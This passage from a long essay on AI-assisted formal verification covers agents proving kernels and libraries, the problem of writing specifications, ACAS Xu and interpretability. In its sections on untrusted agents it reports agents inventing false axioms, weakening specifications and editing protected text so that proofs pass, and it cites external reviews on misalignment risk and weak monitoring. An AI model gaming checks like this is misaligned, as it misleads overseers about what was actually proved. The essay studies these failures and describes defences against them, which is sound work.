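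METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This is useful, and no one could have proved anything comparable about these models. But the conclusion rests mostly on what the models could not do, and only weakly on evidence that they would behave well. It is temporary because each new model may be able to do more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research, and drew on much more of the company's data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought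 the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Financial auditors check standardised claims by agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that people who assess the risk of losing control of AI have neither. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants the evidence to be open so that safety standards don't have to depend on somebody's private judgment. In METR's October review, for instance, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

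## Is the obstacle the labour of writing proofs?

Existing programs usually went unverified because writing the proofs took too much work. If that was the only obstacle, most legacy code could have been verified with enough effort, and making proofs easier to write might help with neural networks too. AI agents have now reduced the work enough that we can test whether it was the only obstacle.

### seL4 and two early retrofits

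People often use seL4, the kernel that confined the helicopter's camera software, to gauge how much labour verification takes. Its developers designed the kernel and its proof together, so they could change code that turned out to be hard to verify. Even so, the original proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, is roughly 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C.

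The seL4 project says that nobody has found verified code departing from its specification since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

Early attempts to verify existing code had mixed results. The Verisoft XT project tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, but never completed the proofs. In 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues had more success with a much smaller program, the TimSort routine in Java's standard library. Their proof failed at first because the code didn't always maintain a condition that its programmers relied on, so it could crash on certain very large arrays. They corrected the code and proved that the new version cannot crash in this way. Experts could therefore add proofs to a few hundred lines of existing code, but it was unclear whether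 the Hyper-V proofs were left unfinished because of the program's size or for a more fundamental reason.

### An existing kernel verified in 102 days

The teaching kernel xv6 is a better test, because nobody wrote it to be verified. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly include a file system and run on several processor cores, whereas the verified version of seL4 uses a single core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, to write the proof. The work took 102 days, including developing the framework for reasoning about the hardware, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus some rented servers.

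Even if both of them had worked on it every day, the total would be just over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ, and because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on logics and processor models that did not exist in 2009. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of more than thirty.

They changed little of the kernel apart from fixing bugs, and made the proof fit the code even when the code was correct for an obscure reason. For example, when xv6 loads a program, the program's file lists the memory addresses it needs. A malicious file could list an address at the top of the range, which the kernel already uses. The code doesn't check for this, and the kernel would halt if it reached that address. The proof shows that it never does, because it would first have to allocate memory for all the addresses below,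 and the machine doesn't have that much.

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in `grep`, a text-search program that comes with it. One kernel bug was an integer overflow like the one in Bloch's binary search. After too many links to the same file, the link counter wrapped round to a negative number, and deleting a link then halted the kernel. Another bug went unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator. The emulator starts with a memory feature switched on, but under the RISC-V standard it should start off, so the kernel would have failed on hardware that follows the standard.

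A third bug appeared only when the agents combined two finished proofs. The kernel can send text to the console by two routes, and the proof for each route assumed that route had sole control of the device. Each proof was correct by itself, but the two could not be part of the same theorem. Two messages sent at the same moment could in fact overflow the device's buffer.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds, as the example of the silent machine showed. The kernel may still halt when it runs out of certain resources, such as slots for tracking open files. The proof also assumes that processors reorder memory operations less freely than the RISC-V standard allows.

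More importantly, xv6 is a small, clean program written for students to read, and one of its verifiers, Kaashoek, also helped write it. He already knew what the code was meant to do, while the engineers who worked on PikeOS first had to work that out for code somebody else had written.

### A decoder from production software

Another team used agents in 2026 to verify part of liblzma, the compression library behind the xz file format. The team had rejected SQLite and other programs as unsuitable. liblzma is in everyday use and wasn't written for teaching. The agents finished proofs for 27 C functions, 22 in the decoder and five in supporting code, such as memory allocation. The proofs show that these functions make no memory errors and that, if they finish, their results match a mathematical model. The work on the main decoding function took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days.

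The team had to change the source more than Kaashoek and Zeldovich did. The main function used a C trick called Duff's device, which jumps into the middle of a loop. The proof tool doesn't support this, so the team rewrote the loop as an ordinary state machine. They also replaced a `goto` and some copying of data structures. The theorems are therefore about the rewritten source. To apply them to the released library, someone would have to show that the two versions behave alike.

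The proof attempt did reveal a flaw in the original. When a caller supplies no input, the decoder can do arithmetic on a null pointer, which the C standard leaves undefined. The theorem about the main function excludes this case. It also doesn't cover the best-known attack on liblzma, a backdoor discovered in 2024, because the attacker inserted it when the library was built, not in the decoder's source code.

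### How long the proofs are

Both of these proofs are far longer than seL4's, relative to the code they cover:

| Verified code | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | about 200,000 | 23 |
| xv6, everything in the project | 6,657 | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| xv6, only the part about the kernel | 6,657 | 724,667 | 109 |
| liblzma, main decoding function | 338 | 183,268 | 542 |
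| liblzma, a smaller decoding function | 98 | 5,643 | 58 |

The fairest figure for xv6 is 109. The full 1.6 million lines include 331,166 that ordinary tools generated, as well as a general theory of the hardware and proofs about the programs that run on the kernel. Some of the remaining gap with seL4 comes from proving a theorem about machine instructions instead of C.

The figure of 542 for liblzma is high partly because the main function makes heavy use of C macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands. Its 338 lines become 1,934 before the proof starts, and counting the expanded lines brings the ratio down to 95. Both liblzma functions in the table need about 38 lines of proof for each basic statement in the expanded code, although one has 23 times as many statements as the other.

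Agents also write repetitive proofs. In the files that make up most of the main function's proof, about 42% of the lines are in passages repeated word for word, and the agents wrote out one 18-part argument 63 times. A human expert would have proved it once and reused it. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, the new version was about half as long.

So the length of a proof is no longer a good guide to the human effort it requires. Nobody has to read most of these lines, because the proof assistant checks them. To rely on the xv6 theorem about what appears on the console, people need to trust the model of the processor, the software that checks the proof, and about 4,600 lines of definitions. Longer proofs still take longer to check, and building the whole xv6 project takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

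### What people still had to do

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. Half were 13 words or fewer, and most amounted to "finish the proof of this function". In the longer ones, they told an agent which concepts to use or rejected those it had proposed.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents are "not at all good" at introducing suitable abstractions. In the first proofs about the file system, for instance, the agents described every operation by its effect on the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. After the researchers made the agents define files, directories and a directory tree first, and state the specifications in those terms, the agents could complete the proofs. People also had to work out which part of the kernel owned which data at each moment, which is the hard part of reasoning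 about concurrent programs.

Without such guidance, an agent sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then discarded the work and started again with a more precise request, and in three cases this took three attempts. They say the underlying reason was that they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves.

Some of this may be temporary. When one agent had been stuck on a design for two days, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked two others to review it. About ten rounds of criticism over a few hours fixed the design, and the first agent then completed the proofs in about two hours. But even good agents need supervision. Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their theorem about crashes was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption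 in a long design document, which they hadn't read in full.

People wrote and reviewed the specifications for liblzma and approved any change to their meaning. One agent got stuck because an invariant allowed a combination of states that can never occur in the real program. It stopped, explained why the combination was impossible and suggested a stronger invariant. A person checked the argument and accepted the change. Agents then repaired the proof in the nine places that had to establish the new condition.

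### Agents as provers

Agents rarely seem to need help writing proofs when somebody else has stated what to prove. The xv6 proof uses Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs, which is built on thousands of lemmas that experts had proved by hand. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave 4,257 of these lemmas to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and it proved them all. The agent could read the surrounding files and write each proof however it liked. If the proof assistant rejected a proof, the agent saw the error and tried again, up to thirty times.

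The human proofs are public, so the model may have seen many of them in training. But earlier systems had the same advantage and did much worse. They had proved about one in eight of the 318 theorems in a library about formal languages, while Kan and colleagues' agent proved all of them.

Smaller models have also become better at proving seL4's theorems. The best earlier result was from GPT-4, which proved 27% of a selection of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines, and it proved 52% of 660 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 78% of another set of seL4 theorems by combining a trained model with Isabelle's own search tools. But in all these tests, the seL4 developers had already found the right theorems to prove,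 which was part of the 20 person-years.

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to a real retrofit. The agent verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used by the messaging app Signal, without changing any code that runs. This took 11.4 hours and cost $467. The library's developers had reported that their own proof took three people five months.

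Sun and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. People had given the agent contracts for the library's public functions, a collection of trusted mathematical facts and the order in which to prove things. The agent wrote the proofs and the contracts for the internal functions. The same system verified a second library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. Once people had written the specification, the verification took 15 minutes and cost $4.

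### Accepting proofs from an untrusted agent

A proof assistant rejects invalid proofs, but an agent that can edit files may still get it to accept a result that hasn't been proved. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported proving 97.1% of what was required for curve25519-dalek. When they checked the result by hand, they found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up (an axiom is a statement accepted without proof). Ten of these axioms were false, including one that implied that any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on the library's elliptic curve.

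The agent's instructions had forbidden new axioms, but no software enforced this. Software enforced only one rule, against changing the specification, and that rule held in all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for every kind of cheating they had seen. In a fresh session, the same model found and proved correct versions of all 11 statements for $45. So it had made up axioms for problems it could solve. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overlong sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own notes.

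In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked language models to repair broken Isabelle proofs and marked the text that the models were not allowed to change. Isabelle accepted 144 of the repaired versions, but six of these had altered the protected text. This never happened when a model could edit only the proof itself. The models made slightly fewer valid repairs with this restriction, 29 out of 36 compared with 31 without it.

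Kaashoek and Zeldovich found much the same on xv6. Agents often changed a function's specification to make the proof easier when both were in the same file, so the researchers moved them into separate files. In one case an agent modified the kernel and added an axiom to get round a bug it hadn't recognised. But people only have to guard the main theorem and the axioms, because the main theorem's proof relies on the specifications of internal functions and would fail if an agent weakened one.

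These defences don't help if the main theorem is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved correct in Ada/SPARK, a language for critical systems. Every proof went through, but defects remained, including an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters and a cryptographic key derivation with its parts in the wrong order.

### Keeping a proof up to date

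Software changes, and a proof about the old version may not apply to the new one, even when both do the same thing. Suppose a programmer moves the body of a function into a helper:

```
# before
def lastDigit(n) = n % 10

# after
def helper(n)    = n % 10
def lastDigit(n) = helper(n)
```

A typical proof about `lastDigit` starts by replacing the name with its definition and then reasons about `n % 10`. After the change, the first step produces `helper(n)`, so the next step no longer applies.

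Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 such changes to small Lean programs, each with a proof that the program's behaviour stayed the same, and checked whether the old proofs still worked. When a change moved code into a helper, only 4% of the human proofs survived, compared with 13 to 27% of those by specialised AI models. The human authors had written their proofs to check a benchmark, without trying to make them robust, and the programs were very short. The repairs were usually easy, since changing one name in the proof fixed 51 of the 54 human proofs and 58 of the 85 AI proofs that Mandiga and Li tried to repair this way.

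The xv6 proof is unusually sensitive to changes because it is about the compiled bytes. Adding a line of C can move most of the kernel to new addresses, which affects every proof that mentions a moved address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project. An update typically took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because the new code also changed a specification. They doubt that human engineers would have been willing to repair the proofs after every recompilation.

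The tools change too. In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on the memory-management code of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust. Over six months, the project had to adapt its proofs eight times to new versions of the verification tool. Their system verified 23 previously unverified functions, and the kernel's developers accepted the proofs, although people had to correct some specifications and tidy some proofs. It is too early to know how easy such proofs will be to maintain over many years, which Sun and colleagues call a pressing open question.

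### What cheap proofs change for networks

For software, then, labour was a large part of the obstacle, at least when the code is small and well written and somebody knows what it is for. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) observe in *FM-AGENT* that people long neglected the difficulty of writing specifications because proofs seemed to take more work. They consider specifications one of the main challenges now that machines can write many of the proofs.

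Human labour was never the main obstacle for trained networks, because tools like α,β-CROWN already search for proofs automatically. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a thousand times as much computation might handle only about ten more units. In the liblzma proofs, by contrast, a function with 23 times as many statements needed about 22 times as much proof, and agents can handle that growth by working longer.

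Agents might still help by finding an argument that makes most of the cases unnecessary, as the sorted order of the array does for binary search. But such an argument depends on choosing the right concepts, which is what agents did worst on xv6. People could supply the concepts for xv6 because programmers had already put them in the code, by naming the files and directories and by using locks to control which parts of the kernel could change which data. A network's weights have no such labels, so an agent would have to discover the equivalent concepts itself, if they exist, and the people supervising it would not know them either.

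Maintaining a proof about a network could also be harder. Most updates to the xv6 proof were mechanical, because a function that moves to a new address is still the same function. But further training can change every weight in a network slightly, so there may be no unit or layer whose old proof still applies.

Agents can already help with the software around a network, such as a gatekeeper or the kernel that stops the network from bypassing it. They could also reduce how much of a network verifier people have to trust. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for the evidence that several automatic solvers supply with their answers. They could presumably build similar checkers for network verifiers that produce proofs. People would still need to test these checkers independently, because the agents' own tests passed in every faulty case the paper describes.

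Cheaper proofs also don't supply the specification that a conversational assistant lacks.

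## Can a specification be recovered after a system exists?

Whether people can supply a missing specification afterwards depends on why it is missing. Someone may once have known exactly what the system should do but left no usable record. Perhaps nobody wrote it down, but users would agree on what the system should do if asked. Or perhaps nobody, including the developers, ever had a precise idea of it.

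### Why the specification is missing

The PikeOS developers knew the purpose of their call for changing a thread's priority, even though the manual doesn't say what other threads can do while it runs. An engineer can reconstruct such facts from the code, the tests and any programmers who are still around. Beckert and colleagues consider this much harder than writing the specification along with the code, but there is a right answer to find.

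Other requirements go unwritten because they seem too obvious, such as that an archive program should give back the files people put into it, or that two aircraft shouldn't collide. Everyone already accepts these requirements, so the work is in stating them precisely.

Some old software never had a precise purpose. A search engine, for example, should put the best results first, and a video player should balance a sharp picture against the risk of a pause. Programmers choose a formula that seems to work, and that formula becomes the only exact definition of the goal.

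Most networks belong with the search engine, but the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is an exception. Its developers trained its networks to imitate a table of advice, so a record of what they wanted still exists. With handwritten digits, people agree on nearly every image but can't turn that agreement into a rule about pixels. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) remark in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing such a rule by hand would be no easier than programming the recognition itself. A conversational assistant is even harder to specify, because people disagree about whether a given answer is too blunt or too cautious, and no developer has decided every case.

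### Reading a specification off a program's behaviour

Michael Ernst proposed inferring specifications from the programs themselves, using a tool called Daikon. Daikon runs a program on test inputs, records the values of the variables, and checks them against a long list of possible invariants. It drops an invariant as soon as a recorded value contradicts it, and reports those that hold over enough tests.

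Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, illustrate this with a function that adds y to a stored number and returns the new total. Four of the recorded runs are:

| Stored number before | y | Stored number after | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

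A candidate such as "the stored number is even at the start" fails on the second run. Three others hold on every run: the function returns the new stored number, y is always 1, and the stored number always grows by 1. Only the first describes the function. The other two hold because every test used y = 1, and a run with y = 5 would rule out both.

Daikon did better on a textbook program that sums an array. It recovered every condition the textbook's author had stated and one he had left out, that the variable n must equal the array's length. It also reported that arrays have between 7 and 13 elements, because the test arrays had those lengths.

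The tool's developers call its output "likely" invariants for this reason. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a stack that appears never to hold an empty reference. The stack would accept one, but the tests never added one. Engineers can weed out such accidents with a verifier, which tries to prove that each proposed property holds in every possible run. More than 95% of the properties that Daikon proposed were provable with one Java verifier.

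But proof removes only claims that are false of the program, and a true description of a faulty program includes its faults. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking a language model for a program that removes duplicates from a list. A typical answer turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], but a user who wanted only the numbers that occur once would expect [1, 3, 4]. A tool that infers a specification from runs of this program could report that every number in the input also appears in the output. This is true for all lists, so the proof would succeed even though the program doesn't do what the user wanted.

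Language models can sometimes avoid this trap because they can also read a description of what the code is meant to do. In tests on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, conditions that models wrote from such descriptions caught about one in eight, including some that Daikon had missed. This helps only if someone has written a correct description.

### Requirements that do not depend on the purpose

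An engineer can require some things of a program without knowing what it is for. For instance, no C program should read memory outside its arrays. Most modules of the security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* have only this kind of proof, which rules out overflows, reads outside an array and the use of uninitialized variables but doesn't show that the code computes the right thing.

A proof of memory safety is very useful for old C code because attackers often exploit memory errors. But the same proof would cover both a good network and a dangerous one, so it is much less useful for trained networks.

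Engineers can also use an older version of the program as the specification. When they translate C into Rust or rewrite a function to make it faster, they can require the new code to give the same results as the old, even if nobody remembers the reasons for those results. This preserves the trust users have built up in the old version, but also its bugs. A faithful translation of Java's old binary search would crash on the same enormous arrays.

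The same method works for networks. Ladner and Althoff proved a limit on how far a replacement network can differ from GPT-2, and that limit is a specification of this type. It doesn't require a definition of good writing, and it doesn't show whether GPT-2 writes well.

### A good retrofitted specification

Unix users broadly agree on what a command shell should do, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich turned part of that agreement into their theorem about xv6. The theorem allows only two kinds of response to `echo hello world`: `hello world` or a listed error, such as the shell being unable to start `echo` because memory has run out. It also covers several other commands and ways of combining them. If the user saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for the letter "a", the only correct output is "again".

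A user can overwrite the shell program, and the theorem then no longer restricts what appears on the console, although the kernel stays intact. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one process can't learn another's secrets, which would need a separate proof.

This is a good specification because its terms refer to things people can observe and identify in the same way. Console output is a sequence of bytes, so two people comparing it with the theorem will agree on whether it is legal. The permitted errors are also listed, so nobody can excuse a wrong output as one more permitted error.

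Now take the requirement that an assistant does not deceive the user. Each part of it resists this treatment:

- To deceive people is to give them a false belief, but no variable in the computer records what the user believes. One reader may be misled by a sentence that another reads correctly.
- A false belief is false about the world, so the specification needs a standard of truth for everything the assistant might discuss.
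- Deception differs from an honest mistake in what the speaker knows or intends. There is no reliable way to read either from a model's weights, and it is debatable what the words mean when applied to a model.
- Some falsehoods are harmless because the user asked for them, as in a short story or a game of bluff.

A simpler rule, such as "never output a false statement", would forbid the short story and every honest mistake. It would also let an assistant selling a used car say that the car passed its last inspection, without mentioning that the inspection was nine years ago.

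This difficulty isn't confined to deception. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that properties of systems that generate content are harder to identify, define and formalise than those of classifiers. *Agents as Software* (2026) suggests specifications for AI agents that can include conditions in ordinary language. A developer might then prove that no message reaches the user unless a judge has classified it as honest. This theorem would be precise, but it would be about the judge's verdicts. If the judge is another language model, the trusted base would include a model that applies the word "honest" without a formal definition.

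### The rules for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu probably has the best-known specification of any neural network. Its original table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained 45 small networks to replace it, using less than three megabytes in total. Each network scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

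Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One applies when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the drone at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone is flying at 980 or more. In that situation, the network must not rank "clear of conflict" as the best option. They proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied.

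The property applies when the advice comes too late to help, so it does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, even though it sounds as if it does. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest turn available, 3 degrees per second, moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. The property is still a reasonable check that the network has learned something sensible.

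Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. They may be right, but people changed their view of the requirement to fit the network, and a specification revised this way can end up allowing a bug.

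A different failure was easier to resolve. One network gave advice that disagreed with the original table, so the developers had a reason to think the network was wrong rather than the property. They intended to correct the network by retraining it.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies an idea like Daikon's to one of the ACAS Xu networks. It infers conditions under which the network always gives the same advice, and a verifier then checks them. This revealed properties that nobody had written down, and experts on the system confirmed them. Their judgement was essential because the inference could only show what the network does, not what it should do.

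Each of Katz and colleagues' ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, and none requires the aircraft to stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022) examined that requirement directly in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Checking for collisions requires a world model, and theirs made the networks' task easier by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

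Bak and Tran's search usually found a collision in under a minute. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the network turned it back into the aircraft's path. Random testing would probably have missed many such cases. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 when they started at different heights.

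Researchers could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only under restricted conditions, such as when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The networks satisfied most of the narrow rules but failed the most important requirement, safety.

Even that requirement can't always be met, because no advice can save a slow drone from a faster aircraft whose pilot is determined to hit it. Evaluators therefore tend to compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do well by this measure and still cause a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened, like the one in which the network turned the drone back.

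### Examples, activation patterns and older programs

Nobody can write rules like these for images, so most work on image classifiers uses local robustness, which requires only that small changes to a given example don't change the network's answer. This is easy to state for any classifier because the examples take the place of a definition. But a network that gives every image the same label also meets the requirement. Verifiers usually avoid this problem by starting from examples that the network labels correctly, but that still doesn't specify what should happen to images that aren't close to any example.

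Geng and colleagues measured this gap on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One test image of a 1 differs from the nearest training image by up to 0.53 per pixel. Yet changing that training image by no more than 0.2 per pixel is enough to make the network read it as an 8, so a verified region around it has to stop well short of the test image. In their comparison, regions around the training images covered none of the test images.

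One proposal uses the network's own internal activity as the specification. For each digit, the method records which ReLUs are almost always active and which are almost always inactive across that digit's training images. These units form the digit's activation pattern, which places no constraint on the other units. A verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns the digit's label to every input that produces the pattern.

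The definition of "almost always" involves a tradeoff between including zeros and excluding other digits. When Geng and colleagues used only units that behaved the same way for every training image of a 0, 967 of the 980 zeros among the test images followed the pattern, but so did 20 images of other digits. When they added units that behaved the same way for at least 99% of those training images, only one image of another digit followed the pattern, but the number of zeros that followed it fell to 775.

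The verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, up from none. But the specification now comes from the network it is supposed to check. One test image is labelled 7 but follows the verified pattern for a 1, so the theorem correctly guarantees that the network will classify it as a 1. As with Daikon, somebody has to decide whether the behaviour is right.

In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues look for an independent standard in older software. Neural networks can now choose the picture quality of streamed video and the rate at which a computer sends data. Programmers used to write the rules for both by hand. Researchers had already found strange behaviour in such networks. One kept reducing its sending rate to the minimum even though the connection was excellent.

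Chaudhary and colleagues collect records of what several older programs did and group similar situations. In each group, the network must make a choice that at least one of the older programs made. Suppose the connection is slow, the video player has little video in reserve, and every older program picks one of the two lowest video qualities. The network must then pick one of those two. If the older programs between them made every possible choice in a group, the method imposes no requirement for that group.

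These specifications revealed previously unknown faults in the networks. But Chaudhary and colleagues offer them as guidance rather than strict requirements, because developers use a network to do better than the old rules. When the network and the old rules disagree, the network may have made a mistake or found the improvement the developers wanted. The older programs were also written without a precise definition of good video, so a network that matches them only reproduces their programmers' guesses.

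### Defects that no theorem covered

A specification can be correct and still leave out something important. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a 156-byte file can crash lean-zip's archive reader by declaring that it contains several exabytes of data. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the declared size with the actual size of the file, but nobody had specified that lean-zip must do the same.

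The theorem about compression also doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so on its own it would hold for a library that left every file unchanged.

The security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* passed 49,280 proof checks. One part was a prototype of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. In SSH, both computers derive their encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and an AI agent had swapped two of these values. The proofs for this part covered only errors such as overflows, so they all succeeded despite the swap. The opening exchange also worked, because it didn't use the derived keys. The defect appeared only when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which had derived a different key.

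In another part, an encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Both projects could compare their software with an independent reference, such as `unzip`, OpenSSH or published test data. The original table served as the reference for ACAS Xu. A conversational assistant has no such reference for most of what it does, so a gap in its specification could go unnoticed for much longer.

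### Stating only what must never happen

One can reply that it may be enough to specify a few things a system must never do, rather than everything people want from it. Tegmark and Omohundro's advice to start with easy properties relies on this.

The xv6 theorem, for example, covers any program that a user runs in a sandbox, even one that nobody has verified. The program may be faulty or hostile, but it can't corrupt the kernel, and it can't change any files except through ones that were already open when it started. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved this without knowing the program's purpose, by showing that every instruction it could execute either keeps the program inside its own memory or returns control to the kernel.

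An assistant that works on someone's computer could run under similar restrictions. Its developers can't define "deceives the user", but they can define "deletes a file outside this folder" or "makes a payment that the user has not confirmed on a separate screen". Files and payments already have exact meanings because programmers had to define them to build file and payment systems.

This reply is convincing when harm requires an action that a computer can recognise, but much less so when the harm comes from words. The sandboxed program in xv6 can print anything on the console until the next restart. It could imitate the shell and ask the user to type a password, and the theorem would still hold. Likewise, the rule about payments can't prevent an assistant from persuading the user to confirm a bad payment. Narrow prohibitions are well worth having, but they would do little to prevent deception.

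Someone must also check that even a narrow prohibition means what its author intended. Lahiri calls the general task of turning what a user informally wants into specifications that software can check "intent formalisation". These specifications range from a few tests to a complete description from which a tool generates the program. The main obstacle, he argues, is that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

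Tools can still help the user find mistakes in a specification. A specification should accept correct results and reject wrong ones, and software can test both by checking whether it accepts a correct result and rejects an altered version. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an empty result always satisfies it. The automated check caught the omission, and adding a requirement that every shared element appear in the result fixed it.

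Another tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. If the task is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no specifies that the result shouldn't contain repeats, without writing any logic. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly evaluated from 40% to 84%.

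AI agents aren't yet good at writing specifications without the user. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problem reports from software projects. It solved 85% of the problems without a formal specification and 95% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones usually covered only part of the required behaviour. Newer models may well do better, but Ma and colleagues point out that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal request.

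Lahiri lists as an open question what a condition on the output would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. Asking about specific cases, as TiCoder does, could work for networks where people agree on the answers, as they do about most handwritten digits. But users would often disagree about which of two replies from an assistant was more honest or more suitably cautious. Somebody would then have to decide what the assistant should do, because there would be no earlier intent to recover.

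## Does a trained network have parts that a proof or a repair can use?

Even with a perfect specification, engineers can manage a proof about a large system only if they can divide the proof into parts. In ordinary programs, they usually divide it by function.

### How contracts keep a proof manageable

Suppose a shop's software uses binary search to look up prices:

```
def price(codes, prices, code):
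    i = search(codes, code)
    if i == "absent":  return "not sold"
    return prices[i]
```

The contract for `search` is that if the caller supplies an array in ascending order, `search` returns a position that holds the key, or "absent" if there is none. An engineer can use this contract and the fact that the two lists match to prove that `price` never returns the price of a different product, without considering the loop inside `search` or its invariant. Someone proves the contract once, and any number of other functions can rely on it.

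Checking each function against its contract saves a lot of work. If a program runs 100 functions in turn and each can take 10 paths, the whole program has 10^100 paths. With contracts, the engineer checks 10 paths in each function, or 1,000 in all.

Even bad legacy code provides a starting point. The functions in PikeOS shared so much data that their contracts were hard to write, but each had a name, typed arguments, and a purpose its programmer had in mind. An engineer can guess most of the contract of a function called `search` before reading its code.

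A network is also divided into layers and units, but people choose this division before training, and it doesn't indicate what any unit will end up doing. One could write an exact contract for a unit by stating its weights and formula. But a contract is useful when it is much simpler than the code it stands for, and this one would only repeat the calculation.

### Reverse engineering without variable names

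Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a network performs by studying its weights and its activations, the numbers its units output as it runs. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. The weights correspond to the compiled program, as in Karpathy's comparison. The architecture corresponds to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory.

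Engineers can often understand a compiled program even when it has far too many possible inputs to check, because the code is a finite description of what happens on all of them. To understand it, they have to find the variables. A statement such as `y = x + 5` means little until they know what `x` and `y` stand for, and before that they must work out which bytes of memory belong together.

Olah thinks variables matter even more than modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but a program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be much harder. If researchers could find a network's variables, they could read each weight as a description of how one variable affects another.

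Individual neurons are the obvious candidates for parts that a proof or a repair could use, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more variables to represent than neurons stores the variables as overlapping combinations of neurons.

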